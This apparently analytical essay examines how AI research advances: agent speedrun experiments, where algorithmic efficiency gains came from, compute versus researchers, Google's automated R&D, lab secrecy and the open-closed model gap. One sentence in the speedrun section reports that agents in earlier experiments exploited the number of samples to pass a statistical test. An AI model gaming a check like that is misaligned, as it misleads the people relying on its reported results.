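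One possible reason for the lack of new ideas was that the agents spent too much time on existing submissions. By mid-August, Prime Intellect had run a larger experiment without internet access, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covered 153 runs with 18 models, each run on eight H200 processors. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. These are some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

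| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run, in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising, so the table shows selected runs of unequal length. Still, Fable 5 covered 82% of the distance to the human record in under nine days without seeing any of the human entries.

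The agents were no more original without internet access. Prime Intellect writes that "almost every model finds the same winning ideas", and that all of these resemble methods already in the literature. The agents could not have copied one another, because each saw only its own working directory. They probably converged because they had learned from largely the same papers and code, which is how Dasgupta and Maskin explain multiple discovery among people.

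The better agents experimented more carefully. Weak models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or after a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results with several seeds and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together. Kimi K3 worked out cleaner coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, found that they made training worse, and revised its explanation.

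A recipe counted as a record only if its average over eight runs with fixed seeds beat the target by a margin. A recipe no better than the target would manage this about once in a thousand tries. The company introduced such rules after agents in earlier experiments exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The same problem affected the reinforcement-learning variants.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. With access to people's submissions it got down to 2,950 steps, but without them it only went from 3,290 to 3,234. It also had much more time and compute in the first experiment, and help from the staff, so the difference doesn't measure the value of the submissions. But it suggests that human contestants were supplying most of the ideas for a model of that strength, although Fable 5 depended much less on their ideas.

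If most tinkerers run the same few models, their attempts will be highly correlated, so a thousand attempts may discover no more than a few independent ones would. An agent that finds 20 improvements in 700 overnight trials is still useful to the person running it. But if a thousand people gave the same agent the same task, they would mostly find the same 20 improvements, unless some of them had unusual ideas for it to test.

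## Research inside large laboratories

A large laboratory can also run thousands of agents, give each one a different task, and try the best results on a large model. If the most valuable discoveries depend on trials on large models, more independent tinkerers will do little to speed up progress at the frontier, however original they are. The history of pretraining offers some evidence, because researchers have estimated how much compute particular changes saved.

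### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

Researchers took a small modern model, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform as well. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the change of architecture, gives a factor of 21.7. But a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none of them, so the gains overlap.

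That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team therefore trained models of several sizes and found that the benefit of one change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, grew with scale. The LSTM is an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while the Transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

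The other change of this kind concerns how to use a training budget. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to put most of it into a larger model rather than more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but it wasted more and more as models grew beyond that range.

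Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of a large model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Growing model and text at the same rate | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

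The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. By this account, two changes produced 88% of the progress.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the estimate of how LSTMs scale would change the 352 a lot. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data, which the team didn't test, could explain part of that gap. The study ends in 2023 and counts only calculations during training, so it excludes the time and memory saved by FlashAttention. It also excludes gains from training models to reason, which Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 to be equivalent to another tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

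Even so, the result affects how to interpret the long record of rising efficiency, because measured efficiency can rise steadily for years without any new discovery. The compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this alone makes newer models look about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. The same series of models shows no efficiency growth when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

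Small developers also gained less from the same inventions. For someone training with 10¹⁶ calculations, the team estimates perhaps 20-fold progress, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

### What a small group could have found

Discovering the Transformer took little compute, although getting the full benefit from it took a great deal. Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 with translation models trained on eight graphics processors, the larger one for three and a half days. A university group could have afforded that, and academics had already published the central mechanism, attention, in 2014. The Transformer beat the LSTM several times over even in small models, so researchers didn't need a huge training run to see that it was better.

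DeepMind's finding about how much text a model of a given size should be trained on was much harder for outsiders to reach. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some with as many as 16 billion weights. Even OpenAI had made a mistake in its 2020 advice, which later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models behind it. DeepMind may have had a substantial lead, since at least one other group with enormous resources had apparently not worked out the rule. In April 2022, within a week of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion weights but was trained on only 780 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 20 under DeepMind's rule.

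Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A hobbyist would discard such a method after the first trial. A laboratory that screens its ideas on small models, which is the usual way to save compute, would discard it too, but a laboratory has enough compute to retest some rejected ideas on large models.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. About half could still have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. At the speedrun's price of $24 an hour, eight H100s cost about $17,000 a month, which many university groups and small firms could pay.

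Barnett's result suggests that small groups could take part in much more pretraining research than the NTIA's argument about compute implies. But half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain. If two changes produced most of the progress, each half's share of the gain depends heavily on where those two fall, and the Transformer and the scaling rule would probably fall in different halves. The list also comes from two models whose developers published their methods, so it can't include anything the closed laboratories have kept secret. And the most demanding innovations are getting harder for small groups to develop, since Barnett found that the resources used to develop them have doubled every year.

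Small groups could have done most of this work without released weights, but they would have needed someone to try the idea on a large model afterwards, as Moonshot did with Muon.

### How compute and researchers combine

A laboratory that wants to go faster can hire more people, run more agents or buy more processors. How much the extra researchers achieve depends on whether they can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing cleverer small experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on researchers, L, and compute, K, it is

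research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, an organisation that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

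In this example, L and K both start at 1, and the number of researchers then increases tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its old level. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research rises to (½ × √10 + ½)², or about 4.3 times its old level.

| σ | Ten times the researchers, same compute | A hundred times the researchers, same compute | Ten times both |
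| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 10 times |

With σ at 0.5, research can at most double, even with a million researchers, because they would be waiting for processors. The overlap that Jones's λ describes is a separate limit that compounds this one. If λ is 0.5, the factor of 4.3 in the table yields about twice as many new ideas.

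Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and researchers are substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a second version that accounts for how large the best models have become.

The second version can reverse the result. Suppose, for example, that computation becomes ten times cheaper while the best models become 100 times larger. A laboratory now pays a tenth as much per calculation, but ten times as much for an experiment at the scale of the best models. If it spends more on compute, an economist who looks at the price of a calculation will conclude that it is replacing people with cheap machines, while one who looks at the price of a large experiment will conclude that it needs those experiments enough to keep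 paying for them as they get more expensive.

Both descriptions could be right for different kinds of research. People can compare optimizers or ways of encoding positions in small models, so cleverness can replace some compute in that work. But Kaplan and colleagues, however clever, could not see what would happen at sizes they hadn't tried. There is also too little data to tell which description is right on average, because four companies over 11 years give at most 44 yearly observations, and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021.

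Nobody seems to have published a firmer estimate since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements and deliberately leaves out the limits that experiments impose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a different limit, training compute. In one version of its model, a better algorithm raises capabilities only if the developer has enough training compute to use it, so even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would not raise capabilities until the developer had more processors. The paper treats it as conclusively shown that past progress favoured large scales, but experiments on models with 29 million weights cannot support that much confidence.

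Independent tinkerers have some compute of their own but usually can't combine it. A thousand people with eight processors each have 8,000 in total, but none of them can run an experiment that needs more than eight. A laboratory with 8,000 processors can run a thousand small experiments one week and a single large experiment the next.

### Automated research at Google

AI agents let a laboratory add researchers without hiring more staff, so Google DeepMind's recent experience is a rough test of whether more researchers speed up discovery. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code by October 2026, yet the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini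 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

A company can automate most of its coding and gain little research speed. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project writing code, 30% planning experiments and interpreting the results, and 40% waiting for training runs. If agents write the code ten times as fast, the project takes 73% as long as before, so research goes 1.37 times as fast. If the agents took no time at all, it would still go only 1.43 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that does the same tasks more efficiently from AI that can take over tasks only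 people could do before. As long as the tasks are complements, the remaining tasks limit the gain from doing some of them more efficiently.

Seven weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

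The two statements may be compatible. Agents may have improved substantially between the work the October report covered and the interview. A company can also release models more often without making faster progress from year to year. And AI may have contributed even if the rate of progress was steady, because research may be getting harder, in which case the laboratory would have slowed down without the agents.

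The October finding is nevertheless the better evidence. Google based it on an index and on counts of code changes, and published it in a document about risk, where a company has reason to be careful. Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement in an interview, and the company has a commercial interest in that judgement. According to The Next Web, the company's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis" while conceding that current revenue doesn't cover the spending. But Google also had a motive to play down acceleration in October, since a finding of rapid self-improvement could have brought calls for tighter safeguards.

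Experts had already split along similar lines at a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some expected automated research to lead to rapid acceleration, while others regarded AI as one more software tool for researchers. Google's figures fit the second view better for the period up to October 2026, but they cover only one company, and agents are improving quickly.

### Coordination and secrecy

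A laboratory can tell its staff what colleagues have tried, including what failed. It can assign a team to an unfashionable idea that nobody would choose for the sake of their career, and it can pay for dull comparisons. These are large advantages over a forum, where hardly anyone posts about failures and most people want to try the method everyone is talking about.

Being part of one company doesn't guarantee any of this. Google and DeepMind had the same owner when PaLM and the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues came out in the same fortnight. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) describes DeepMind at that time as a semi-autonomous laboratory in London. Google's researchers had spent one of the largest training budgets in history on PaLM, which was too big for its data by DeepMind's calculations. The company merged its two main AI laboratories the following year.

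Teams also compete for processors, so a laboratory's total compute overstates what its researchers can use for experiments. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, from August 2026, describes a desperate fight over processors between Gemini and Google's cloud business, and attributes part of DeepMind's troubles to poor allocation. The article also put DeepMind's chance of regaining the lead at zero, but a Gemini 4 model was top of Artificial Analysis's ranking by the end of October, so the article's other judgements deserve some caution.

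Laboratories mostly do not coordinate with each other. A company that finds a valuable method has good reason to keep it secret, because rivals could otherwise use it for free, and the profits from it help pay for the next large experiment. Other laboratories then have to rediscover the method themselves.

The coverage formula gives a rough estimate of how much work this wastes. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and five laboratories, each able to test 20. If one manager assigned the work, they would test all 100. If each laboratory chooses its 20 at random without telling the others, the chance that all five miss a given idea is 0.8^5, or 33%, so together they test about 67. A hundred individuals who each choose one idea at random test about 63, so five laboratories that are perfectly organised internally but keep secrets from one another would do only slightly better than a crowd with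 no organisation.

Real laboratories may overlap more than they would if they chose at random, because they hire from the same universities and from each other, and their researchers read the same papers. Staff who change employers take some knowledge with them, which reduces the repetition. Secrecy can also preserve variety, as in Zollman's simulations, because a team that can't see its rivals' early results won't abandon its own approach to copy them.

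The best-documented case of duplicated research is the training of reasoning models. DeepSeek and Moonshot each had to develop their own method because OpenAI kept its method secret. The secrecy also delayed outsiders by four months. After DeepSeek published its method, TinyZero's developers reproduced the main effect within days.

Duplicating a large experiment costs far more than duplicating a prompt. If five laboratories each spend $10 million to learn that the same change to an architecture doesn't help, $40 million of the total buys only a check on the result. The laboratories can't easily avoid this duplication, because sharing their failures would help competitors almost as much as sharing their successes.

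Concentrating research therefore seems to work best when an idea needs a large trial that one organisation can run. When a small trial is enough, a laboratory gains less from its size, and publication matters more than who does the work. A laboratory that published everything would combine most of the advantages of size and publication, but it would need another way to pay for its processors.

### The gap between open and closed models

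People often judge progress in open-weight models by how far the best ones trail the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

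These figures compare companies, and Moonshot and Amazon differ from OpenAI mainly in what they do with the weights after training. This month's figure would be the same if tinkerers stopped work tomorrow.

The gap can also shrink without any discovery, as when an open developer trains on a closed model's written output and acquires an ability that someone else worked out. A closed laboratory can make the gap look smaller by holding back its best model. The gap is more useful for tracking how quickly abilities spread once somebody has them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of open-source models partly for that reason.

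The gap between the best closed and open models also would not show the effect of a discovery that everyone adopts. Suppose the best closed model scores 160 on some index, the best open model scores 155, and both scores rise by 15 points a year. The open model is four months behind. If a student then publishes a technique that adds five points to any model, and both developers adopt it, the scores become 165 and 160. The open model is still four months behind, even though the student's technique has made every later model arrive four months earlier.

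A discovery by outsiders could even widen the gap between them and the largest closed laboratories. If a student found another change like the Transformer, whose benefit grows with compute, the companies with the most compute would gain the most from it. Anyone who judged outsiders by the gap would then conclude that they were falling behind.
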